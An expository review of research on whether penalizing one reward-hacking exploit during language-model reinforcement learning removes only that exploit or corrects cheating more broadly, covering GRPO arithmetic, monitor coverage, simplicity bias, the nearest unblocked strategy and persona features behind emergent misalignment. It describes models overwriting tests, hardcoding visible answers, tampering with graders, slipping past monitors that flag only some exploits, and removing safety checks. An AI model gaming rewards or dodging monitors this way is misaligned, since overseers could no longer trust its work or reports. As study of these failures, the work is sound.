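# Does penalizing one exploit suppress only that exploit or correct a model more broadly? Inductive-bias arguments and evidence

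## What is left open when a model is penalized for one exploit?

After training a language model to continue a very large body of ordinary text, developers train it further to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks on a computer. During this later training, a model sometimes learns an exploit, which is a way to score well on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted. Developers who notice the exploit can train the model against it, but it is much less clear what happens to the exploits they have not noticed. The penalty might remove only the exploit it targets, or it might make the model less inclined to cheat in general, and there are arguments and experiments on both sides.

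### Rewards, and how models exploit them

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler of the two main methods. Developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to predict each next token in them, so it learns to write similar answers to similar requests. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method adjusts the model token by token, whereas learning from human feedback uses judgments of whole answers and can also show the model which kinds of answer to avoid.

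In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and an update rule changes the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely. For open-ended requests, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. For code, it can come from a program that runs tests. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the update for each attempt depends on its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose eight of ten attempts at a programming task pass the tests and earn 1, while two fail and earn 0. The average is 0.8, so training makes the passing attempts, which are 0.2 above it, more likely and the failing attempts, which are 0.8 below it, less likely. (The algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the scale of the update but not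 its direction.) The calculation does not depend on how an attempt passed the tests.

Passing the tests is only a proxy for working code, and a user's rating is only a proxy for a helpful conversation. Models therefore find unintended strategies that score highly on the proxy, as *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains for lay readers. In one early case from that overview, a simulated boat drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race. Using an exploit to obtain reward in training, or a good grade in a test, is usually called reward hacking.

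*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment with an exact definition of reward hacking. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the model never sees, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A reward hack is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Two of the models cheated in different ways. One cheated on about 96% of puzzles, essentially always by rewriting the test so that any answer passed. A smaller model, trained with reinforcement learning but without the supervised stage before it, cheated on about 61%, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. Even on one small puzzle, then, there is more than one way to cheat, and a developer may know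 about some of them and not others.

### Penalties reach only what a monitor flags

To train against an exploit, developers add a monitor, either a simple rule or another language model, that reads each attempt and flags unwanted behaviour. They then lower the reward for every flagged attempt. Khalifa and colleagues gave honest solutions a reward of 1, failures 0, and successful cheats 1 − *p*, with *p* set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

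Even at the largest of these values, a flagged cheat still earns 0.25, which is more than an honest attempt that fails. The penalty works because training compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Once enough honest solutions lift that average above 0.25, the flagged cheat falls below it and training makes it rarer. The penalty changes only the rewards of flagged attempts and contains no general description of cheating.

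Much therefore depends on what the monitor flags, and no monitor flags everything. Whether a program does what its user wanted depends on the user's intent, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, observes that nobody can measure intent directly. Tests and graders approximate it, and they can become inadequate if the model improves faster than they do. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds the same limitation into its definitions. Its monitor outputs 1 when it detects unintended behaviour and 0 otherwise, and the paper states explicitly that a 0 does not mean the attempt is free of such behaviour.

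*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) illustrates the range of exploits a monitor has to cover. It sorts the exploits of AI agents into six categories: reading answers from files that are not part of the task, tampering with the grading code, skipping required steps and faking their results, exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads the output, tailoring a solution to the visible checks, and disrupting the grading altogether. A rule-based classifier assigns the categories automatically. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three mistaken flags and no missed exploits. This is a good result for familiar kinds of exploit, but Thaman warns that the rules may not catch new strategies from future models, and a hand check of 50 unflagged runs could easily miss a rare exploit.

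Developers of large models face the same problem at a bigger scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. During a freeze of about a month, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments were not detected at all. Repairing an environment so that the exploit no longer works often works better than a penalty; Thaman cut exploit rates by 88% with simple repairs. But a developer has to know about a loophole to repair it, just as they do to penalize it.

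### A model with two exploits

On tasks where cheating is possible, a hypothetical coding model works honestly 60% of the time, uses exploit A 30% of the time and uses exploit B 10% of the time. In exploit A, the model overwrites the tests so that they always pass. In exploit B, it leaves the tests alone and writes a program that only returns the answers the visible tests expect. The monitor checks whether the test file has changed, so it flags every use of A and no use of B. Real monitors seldom separate exploits this neatly.

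Now the developers penalize A until it never occurs on the training tasks. Write *h*, *a* and *b* for the shares of honest work, exploit A and exploit B. The three shares always add up to 1, and the training has forced *a* to 0. What remains is

*h* + *b* = 1,

one equation with two unknowns. A model with *h* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfies it. So does a model with *h* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, and so does one with *h* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, in which every former use of A has turned into a use of B. All three avoid A perfectly. The penalized cases cannot distinguish them, because in none of those cases did the model use B.

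The same holds for A itself outside the training tasks. Training has brought *a* to 0 on those tasks, but the rule "never do A on tasks of this sort" fits that result as well as "never do A" does. Because the model has billions of weights and training corrects a limited number of cases, very many different weight changes would produce the same good behaviour on those cases and different behaviour elsewhere.

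This is the usual situation in machine learning. Suppose a curve has to pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The straight line *y* = *x* does, but so does *y* = *x* + *c*·*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) for every value of *c*, since the added term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 3 the formula gives 3 + 6*c*, which can be any number. More precise measurements at the same three points would not help, so something other than the data has to determine *c*. If the fitting procedure discourages curvature by penalizing every power of *x* above the first, it chooses *c* = 0 and predicts 3 at *x* = 3.

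Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a long polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of *x* to explain soft inductive bias, his term for a preference for some solutions over others even when they fit the data equally well. The idea is much older than modern neural networks. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Mitchell also argued, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts, that consistency with the examples is never enough to choose a generalization, and that a learner that only stored its examples could not predict anything else. Every learner that generalizes therefore has some inductive bias.

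When developers penalize exploit A and nothing in training directly rewards exploit B, the inductive bias of the training procedure determines what happens to B. For a language model, that bias has several likely sources. Training starts from the pretrained weights, the architecture makes some changes easier than others, and the optimizer reaches some solutions sooner than others. It is harder to say what overall preference these sources produce. One can write down a formula for a preference among polynomials, but nobody can yet do the same for training's preference between "stop overwriting tests" and "stop cheating". It is also unclear whether a notion that works for curves carries over to something as high-level as a disposition to cheat.

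### Four outcomes

Four things could happen to the imaginary model. In narrow suppression, exploit A disappears and the model's tendency to use other exploits stays the same. (B's raw share may still rise a little, because the model has to do something else where it would have used A, and it picks B over honest work as readily as before.) In broad correction, the penalty on A also reduces the use of exploits that nobody penalized. In displacement, A disappears and B takes over much of its share. In contextual gating, the behaviour disappears in contexts like those of the corrective training but persists in others, which may differ in the length of the task, its subject, or whether it looks like a test.

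| Outcome | Honest | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Narrow suppression | about 90% | 0% | 10% or a little more |
| Broad correction | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Displacement | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Contextual gating, on tasks like the training tasks | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Contextual gating, on other tasks | 60% | 30% | 10% |

These numbers are also invented, and only their pattern matters. Contextual gating can combine with any of the other three, because it concerns where a change holds, while the others concern which behaviours change. For instance, a model could show broad correction on short tasks and none on long ones.

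Testers who look only for exploit A, on tasks like those in training, will not find it under any of the four outcomes. The model is more honest if the correction was broad, but under the other three outcomes it may still cheat as often as before, in ways or settings that the testers did not check.

### Does exploit B still pay?

Discussions of these outcomes often conflate two questions. The first is what happens to B when B brings no extra reward. For example, the tasks used for the penalty might allow A but not B, and the developers might then measure B on other tasks without further training. Because no attempt at B entered the reward calculation, any change in B must be generalization from the correction of A.

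The other question is what happens when B is still rewarded, in which case incentives matter as well. Suppose the group of ten attempts has the same proportions as the example: six honest attempts, of which four pass, three uses of A and one use of B. Without a penalty, eight attempts earn 1 and the average is 0.8, so training favours A, B and honest success equally, since each scores 0.2 above the average. If a penalty then cuts the reward for A to 0, only five attempts earn 1 and the average drops to 0.5. Each use of A now scores 0.5 below the average, while the use of B scores 0.5 above it, the same as an honest success. Training therefore pushes B up directly, and more strongly than before, whatever effect correcting A may have on B through generalization.

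A rise in B while B is still rewarded is therefore weak evidence about generalization. The penalty on A may well have made the model somewhat less inclined to cheat, but not by enough to outweigh the reward for B. A fall in B under the same reward would be much stronger evidence, since the correction would have had to outweigh that reward.

Experiments have addressed both questions. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which undetected exploits still earned reward, and there a penalty moved the model from one exploit to another. They did not measure how often such settings arise in practice. Khalifa and colleagues found that a penalty in their number puzzles also lowered cheating on two sets of ordinary programming problems, where the model was only being tested and could earn no reward. That result bears on generalization, but the penalty ran throughout the reinforcement learning, so it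 may have kept a habit from spreading rather than undone an existing one.

Exploiting can certainly spread without an incentive. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model to game coding rewards and found that it became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree with users), although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy directly. This doesn't show that a correction spreads in the same way. The two questions are likely to arise together when commercial models are trained, because some environments in a large mix will allow a given undetected exploit and others will not, and developers cannot count the environments that reward an exploit they haven't discovered.

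## Why might training remove only the penalized behaviour?

One line of argument predicts narrow suppression, in which exploit A disappears and the model stays as ready as before to use exploit B. The argument combines four claims:

1. Gradient training favours simple solutions, and an exception ("do not do A") is a simpler change than a reform ("do not cheat").
2. The penalty changes the model only while the model still uses A. Once A stops turning up in the samples, nothing pushes on B.
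3. The attempts that used to go to A then split between honest work and B in the old proportions.
4. A has some easily recognized surface feature, such as a write to the test file, and a model that avoids the feature avoids the penalty.

### Simple functions and small exceptions

Large networks have enough weights to memorize almost any data, yet they usually end up computing fairly simple functions. Researchers in the late 2010s offered two explanations. The first is that simple functions come up far more often than complicated ones when a network's weights are set at random. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the early studies measured complexity with the Lempel-Ziv method, which is roughly how well a function's list of outputs compresses. The second is that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights a little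 after each small batch of examples, first learn something close to a straight-line rule and add complications later.

Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same tendency can do harm. They built data in which either of two features was enough to classify every example, one with a single cut between the classes and the other with several. The networks relied on the single-cut feature, even when the other would have separated the classes by a wider margin. In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues described a mechanism, gradient starvation, that could produce this result. The size of each update depends on the remaining error, so once a simple feature has removed most of the error, little is left to drive the learning of a better one.

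Work from 2025 and 2026 still supports a simplicity bias but finds that it depends on how the network is set up. Mingard and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), found that the probability of a function under random weights falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, and that the bias weakens when the network starts in a more "chaotic" regime. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes networks that use special activation functions and lean toward complexity instead. It also reports that Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have such a strong simplicity bias that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

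Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the condition precise by treating learning as data compression. A learner in their theory picks the solution *p* with the smallest total cost

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*),

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, *N* is the number of examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that the solution's imperfect predictions cost. With few examples *L* dominates and a crude shortcut wins. With many examples the more accurate solution wins, however complex it is. To test the theory, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, in images where the digit's colour and a small watermark also hinted at the answer. As the data grew, the networks switched from one feature to another in the sequence that the formula predicts.

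The formula makes the argument for narrow suppression clearest. Suppose the exception "do not do A" takes 20 bits to specify and the reform "do not cheat" takes 50 (both numbers are invented). Each fits every penalized case, so *D* is zero for both, and the exception's total is 30 bits lower whether the developers penalize a hundred uses of A or a million. More data favours the more complex solution only if some of the data contradict the simpler one, and a monitor that flags only A never supplies such data.

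Most of this research, however, trained networks from scratch. A penalty modifies a large model that already has elaborate behaviour, so what matters is the simplicity of the change, not of the whole network. The closest evidence from language models concerns refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that when developers start teaching a pretrained model to refuse harmful requests, the gradient concentrates on the first few tokens of the refusal. Once a pretrained model has begun an apology, it continues refusing without further training, so the later tokens need almost no correction. Training therefore changes the opening and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely as it was. This is the kind of small change the argument predicts, but the paper derives it from the gradient at the pretrained weights, without relying on a general preference for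 simplicity.

### Why the penalty stops teaching

Treat the model's choice on a task as a pick among options, each with its own score *z*. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities: option *j* gets *p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ). If option *j* earns reward *r*ⱼ, the average reward is *V* = Σₖ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ. Raising *z*ⱼ raises *p*ⱼ at the rate *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) and lowers every other *p*ₖ at the rate *p*ₖ*p*ⱼ. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

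∂*V*/∂*z*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ Σₖ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ = *p*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *V*).

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses this update rule for a single choice among options that each have their own score.

In the running example, honest work makes up 60% of attempts, A 30% and B 10%. If honest work and B both earn 1 and the penalty cuts A's reward to 0, the average reward *V* is 0.7. The pushes on the three scores are then 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 for honest work, 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 for A and 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03 for B. When A has fallen to 1% of attempts, *V* is 0.99 and the push on A has shrunk to about −0.01. When A's share reaches zero, *V* is 1, honest work and B both earn the average, and every push is zero. This holds for any mix of honest work and B, whether B's share is 1% or 40%, so reinforcement learning no longer favours either one.

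In practice the signal disappears even sooner, because training uses only samples. If the model uses A in 1% of attempts, about 90% of groups of ten contain no use of A. Every attempt in such a group earns the same reward, so the update is zero. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which enlarges the effect of the occasional group that contains A but leaves the update at zero in the others. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) finds a similar threshold for rare correct answers, which get negligible signal and cannot recover once their expected number of appearances in a group falls far below one. Exploits that the model has never tried also get no signal. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some reward hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

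Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, observed this kind of fading while training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning to refuse harmful requests. The reward rose quickly and levelled off near its maximum. After about 100 steps the size of the policy-gradient loss dropped sharply, although by then the model was also refusing many harmless requests. They attribute this to gradient starvation and support the explanation with a simplified linear model, which they present as intuition, not proof.

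The derivation assumes that honest work always succeeds. On real tasks, honest attempts sometimes fail, so some training signal remains after A disappears, and it pushes the model toward whichever of honest work and B earns more reward.

### Where the attempts that used A go

Suppose a model works honestly on 60% of attempts, uses exploit A on 30% and uses exploit B on 10%. If training removes A and leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, honest work rises to 0.6/0.7, or 85.7%, and B rises to 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%. This is the baseline for judging whether a correction has spread. B's share has risen by more than four points, but the rise is not displacement, because the model still makes six honest attempts for every use of B. If B's share instead stayed at 10%, the model would have improved slightly, from six honest attempts per use of B to nine.

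Whether training leaves those odds alone depends on the algorithm. Many developers add KL regularization, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, here the model before the penalty. If training maximizes the reward *r* minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, the best policy multiplies each option's old probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the total is 1. Honest work and B earn the same reward, so they get the same multiplier and their ratio stays six to one. If β is small enough, A's probability falls close to zero and B's rises to about 14.3%.

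Without that term the result is different, even if the options share nothing. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) derives that when training pushes one option down, the probability goes mainly to the other common options. In the running example, the first small gradient step changes the shares in proportion to −0.0774 for A, +0.0792 for honest work and −0.0018 for B. This happens because the update contains the factor *p*ⱼ, which makes the push on honest work six times as large as the push on B, although both earn the same reward. After enough small steps to bring A down to 1%, B has fallen to about 3%.

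Other work on reinforcement learning also finds that training favours behaviour that is already common. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to the probability it started with. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that without KL regularization, and with small enough steps, the model eventually settles on a single option. In the example, that option is likely to be honest work, but the same reasoning would favour B if B had been more common than honest work.

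This makes experiments harder to interpret, because the softmax alone can lower the rate of B, even while B still earns full reward, with no change in any general disposition to cheat. The 14.3% figure is therefore a safe baseline in two situations. Either strong KL regularization keeps the other odds fixed, or the model had no chance to use B in the penalized tasks, so training could not directly adjust the choice between B and honest work.

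### Surface features and the nearest unblocked strategy

The monitor in the running example watches only the test file, so a model can avoid the penalty by following the rule "leave that file alone". Such a rule can apply only in certain contexts and need not refer to any goal. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example "My code doesn't hack when signal c is present" and treats such rules as one possible product of reinforcement learning.

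Liu and colleagues tested whether safety training had taught a rule of this sort. They took 150 harmful requests, found the words that most affected the model's refusals, and had another language model write harmless requests using the same words. After ordinary GRPO training, a seven-billion-parameter model refused 98.67% of the harmful requests and 94.67% of the harmless ones. It had evidently learned to react to the words and hardly at all to what the user wanted. The refusals also depended on formatting. When the researchers removed the standard template text around the user's message, the average rate at which the model resisted harmful requests fell by 6.5 points.

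These results support the claim that training can settle on an easy surface feature, but they also show that a simple rule need not be narrow. The rule the model learned covered many harmless requests that nobody meant to penalize. How far a correction based on a surface feature reaches depends on what else has that feature. For example, a rule against touching the test file would not suppress exploit B, and it would also stop the model from repairing a faulty test when a user asks for that. The training data can also change the outcome. When Liu and colleagues added harmless requests containing the sensitive words to the training data and also trained the model to decide the same way without the template, it still refused 98% of the harmful requests but only 32.67% of the harmless ones.

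The suspicion that penalizing one bad behaviour will lead to a closely related one is older than today's language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. The main account, *Nearest unblocked strategy* in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness and which starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers subtract a large amount from its score for administering heroin, the AI turns to cocaine. When they also penalize other known drugs, it starts researching a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it considers paying humans to do so. Each time, the AI's best remaining option is the one most similar to the option the programmers just blocked.

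An earlier version of the text on LessWrong, a discussion forum, stresses that the AI needs no hidden liking for the forbidden thing. Blocking the highest-ranked option just moves the next one to the top. The idea does, however, rest on definite assumptions:

- The agent chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever made the blocked option attractive also makes its neighbours attractive.
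- The set of possible actions is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours. In tic-tac-toe a programmer could list every square that works almost like the centre, so a ban on the centre would hold.
- The developers cannot state completely what they value. A chess program escapes the problem because the rules define exactly what counts as a win.

The language model in the running example meets the last two conditions, since there are many ways to cheat on a programming task and nobody can write down a full test of what the user wanted. It is much less certain that the model meets the condition on the agent. If it ranks its options by expected score and uses B wherever it would have used A, then B takes over all of A's share and rises to 40%. This is displacement, and it predicts a larger increase than narrow suppression, under which B rises only to 14.3%. But if a model overwrites tests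 only because training made that sequence of actions more likely, it has no such ranking, and blocking A does not make B the next choice.

The heroin story also differs from reinforcement learning because its programmers edit the AI's goal directly and leave the rest of the goal unchanged. In reinforcement learning, developers change the reward, and the reward changes the weights. The criterion that made A attractive is itself stored in the weights, so training may alter it. In the discussion below the Arbital article, a commenter addressed as Paul objects that an AI that maximizes an explicit goal minus a few improvised penalties looks hopeless from the start, so sensible developers would not build one. A defender of the article replies that advanced agents will probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options anyway.

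Training today sometimes involves repeated patching. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) presents a method that looks for new exploitative patterns while a model trains and adds penalties for them. In counselling and creative-writing tasks, this led to better responses than training on the reward model alone. The method can only penalize patterns that already appear in the model's outputs. A need for continual updates is consistent with similar exploits replacing penalized ones, but it is weak evidence for this because the reward model kept rewarding such patterns.

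### Is an exception simpler, and are the options separate?

The argument from simplicity depends on the exception being the smaller change. "Do not overwrite the tests" is a short instruction, but the length of an English sentence is a poor guide to how much a network's weights must change. To create the exception, training has to alter the model's behaviour in the situations where it would have used A while leaving intact whatever produces cheating elsewhere. If the model already has a general tendency to cheat, weakening that tendency might take a smaller change. Which change counts as simpler also depends on the measure of simplicity. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable to begin with. If "simple" is used that way, the claim that training picks the simpler change is true by definition and predicts nothing.

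Several exceptions can be more complex than one reform. With the invented figures from before, one exception takes 20 bits and a reform takes 50, but three exceptions take 60. *The behavioral selection model* similarly argues that in reinforcement learning, a collection of piecemeal rules does badly whenever a new training environment falls outside all of them, and the updates then strengthen more general motives that work across environments. It allows that piecemeal rules could be enough if developers use only a handful of reward functions. Both arguments suggest that narrow suppression is most plausible when developers penalize one exploit in one kind of task, and becomes less plausible as they penalize more exploits.

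The calculations about fading and redistribution gave every option a separate score. In a real network the options share weights. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, study a simple case in which each option's score is a weighted sum of its features, and training adjusts the weights. The gradient becomes

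φᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)*r*,

where π lists the probabilities of the options, *r* their rewards and φ their features. Everything after φᵀ is the familiar push *p*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *V*) for each option. Multiplying by φᵀ adds up the pushes on all the options that share a feature.

Suppose exploits A and B share one feature, "cheating", A also has a feature of its own, and the score of honest work is fixed. Developers penalize A on tasks that offer only honest work and A. The penalty pushes the common weight and A's own weight down equally, so B's score falls half as much as A's, even though the model never had a chance to use B. If training cuts the odds of A against honest work by a factor of 100, it cuts the odds of B by a factor of 10, from 1:6 to 1:60. On tasks that allow all three options, B's share is then about 1.6%, compared with about 14% if A and B had nothing in common. If the common feature enters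 the scores at half strength, B's score falls only a fifth as much as A's, and B's share is about 6%. The penalty still fades as A disappears, but the stronger the common feature, the further B has fallen by then.

Two experiments suggest that real exploits do share something. Khalifa and colleagues found that the effect of a penalty carried over from number puzzles to ordinary programming problems. As the penalty grew, the rate of cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on the other. Beigi and colleagues used a trained auditor to spot exploitation. When they applied their method to sycophancy alone, the rate at which the model gamed coding tasks fell from 61.3% to 48.2%. If the two exploits were fully separate options, that rate would not have fallen. But their auditors also transferred slightly between sycophancy and code gaming, scoring between 0.55 and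 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the fall may therefore have come from the auditor catching a little code gaming directly, rather than from anything the two behaviours share inside the model.

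## Could one correction shift a persona that many behaviours share?

If exploits A and B share something inside a model, the leading candidate is a character. A model that predicts human text well has to keep track of who is speaking, because a careful engineer and a con artist would continue the same email differently. According to the persona argument, pretraining therefore builds internal features for kinds of character, and later training mostly turns these features up or down. A model might overwrite tests because training has turned up a feature like "a programmer who cuts corners". Penalizing the overwriting could then turn that feature down and weaken every other behaviour that depends on it, including exploits that no monitor has flagged.

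### How training could select a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a pretrained model can simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model behaves. For a training example with input *x* and output *y*, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predict that the example will make the Assistant more like that character. They also think deep learning probably has an inductive bias toward reusing characters, because pretraining has already built flexible machinery for simulating people with goals, and adapting it is easier than learning goal-directed behaviour from scratch.

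In the running example, a penalty on A could also reduce B. Suppose the 60% honest work, 30% A and 10% B come from a model that plays two characters, each half the time. The diligent coder always works honestly. The corner-cutter works honestly on 20% of tasks, uses A on 60% and uses B on 20%. If training acts as evidence about which character to play, each example without A counts against the corner-cutter, who avoids A only 40% of the time. Five such examples multiply the odds of the corner-cutter by 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. The model then plays the corner-cutter on about 1% of tasks, and B falls from 10% to about 0.2%.

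But training could also change the corner-cutter's habits without changing how often the model plays that character. If the corner-cutter stops using A and keeps its even odds between honest work and B, the model ends up using B on 25% of tasks. That is more than the 14.3% expected if the options were all separate, because the corner-cutter still handles the tasks where it used A, and it now uses B on half of them.

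The update rule for rewards changes both the corner-cutter's overall score and that character's own score for A. With A's reward cut to 0, the corner-cutter's average reward is 0.4 and the whole model's is 0.7, so the push on the corner-cutter's overall score is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.15. The push on its score for A is 0.5 × 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.12. So even if personas exist, the outcome depends on whether training more easily changes which character the model plays or what that character does.

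Marks and colleagues qualify their own view. They think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning works just like weighing evidence, and they do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They expect that much more post-training could produce goal-directed behaviour with no persona behind it. They note that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence from inside models toward their view.

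### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Most of the evidence for persona features comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, which suggested something different about whoever was writing it.

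Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o, a chat model made by their employer, OpenAI. They first reproduced the effect in other fields. For each of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not.

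Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded bad advice. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. It writes each activation as a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, in which the *d*s are fixed directions and only a few of the *f*s differ from zero at any one time. Each direction is a feature, and researchers can often work out its meaning by reading the texts that activate it most. The search then went in three steps:

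1. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations that GPT-4o produced while reading pretraining text.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and graded the answers. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

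The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

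Their explanation is that a malicious character makes the bad answers more likely, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss and also brings out its other behaviour. More than one character seems to be involved, though. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the satire features did produce factual errors. Different bad datasets activated different mixtures of features. A correction that weakens one of these features could leave the others unchanged.

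Reward hacking fits this pattern less well. Wang and colleagues tested a relative of o3-mini that had learned during reinforcement learning to hack unit tests about 80% of the time, and a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of test hacking. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools they lacked, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. The toxic persona was more active in the GPT-4o version than in a version without the hacking, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites other experiments in which models began sabotaging safety work at about the same point in training as they began reward hacking, and interprets the timing as a sign of a broad shift.

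The o3-mini experiment also included a comparison model trained on the same kind of programming tasks with a stricter grader. It hardly ever tried to hack, and its deception about missing tools declined during training. This suggests that stopping one exploit can improve behaviour elsewhere, although the strict grader prevented a habit from forming rather than correcting an established one.

### Are the features older than the fine-tuning?

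The argument depends on these features coming from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the autoencoder comparison on four open models with about 8 to 27 billion parameters and searched for text that activates the features. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made every model misaligned, at rates between 17% and 35%. About a fifth of the features they had hand-picked as likely causes also produced misalignment when used to steer an aligned model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Google's Gemma 3, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, well above the rate from any fine-tuning. Features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect.

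Steering in the opposite direction brought some misaligned models back to about 1% misalignment. But in two of the four models, the features that were best at causing misalignment failed to realign the model across all three subjects. A feature that can produce a behaviour is evidently not always the one causing it in a given model.

Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and read the ones that activated the features most. The documents came from an open collection, used as a stand-in because the companies do not disclose their pretraining data. The top documents included recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The format or the machine-written phrasing must therefore have mattered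 as well as the subject matter.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also complicates the picture. Changing the text about AI that models read during pretraining changed how often they misbehaved by default, but did not make them meaningfully more resistant to later bad fine-tuning. If personas are the mechanism, better examples of AI in the pretraining text do not seem to remove the bad personas that fine-tuning can still bring out.

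Nadaf tested more directly whether the structure exists before any bad training. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model already trained as an assistant. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects, including code.

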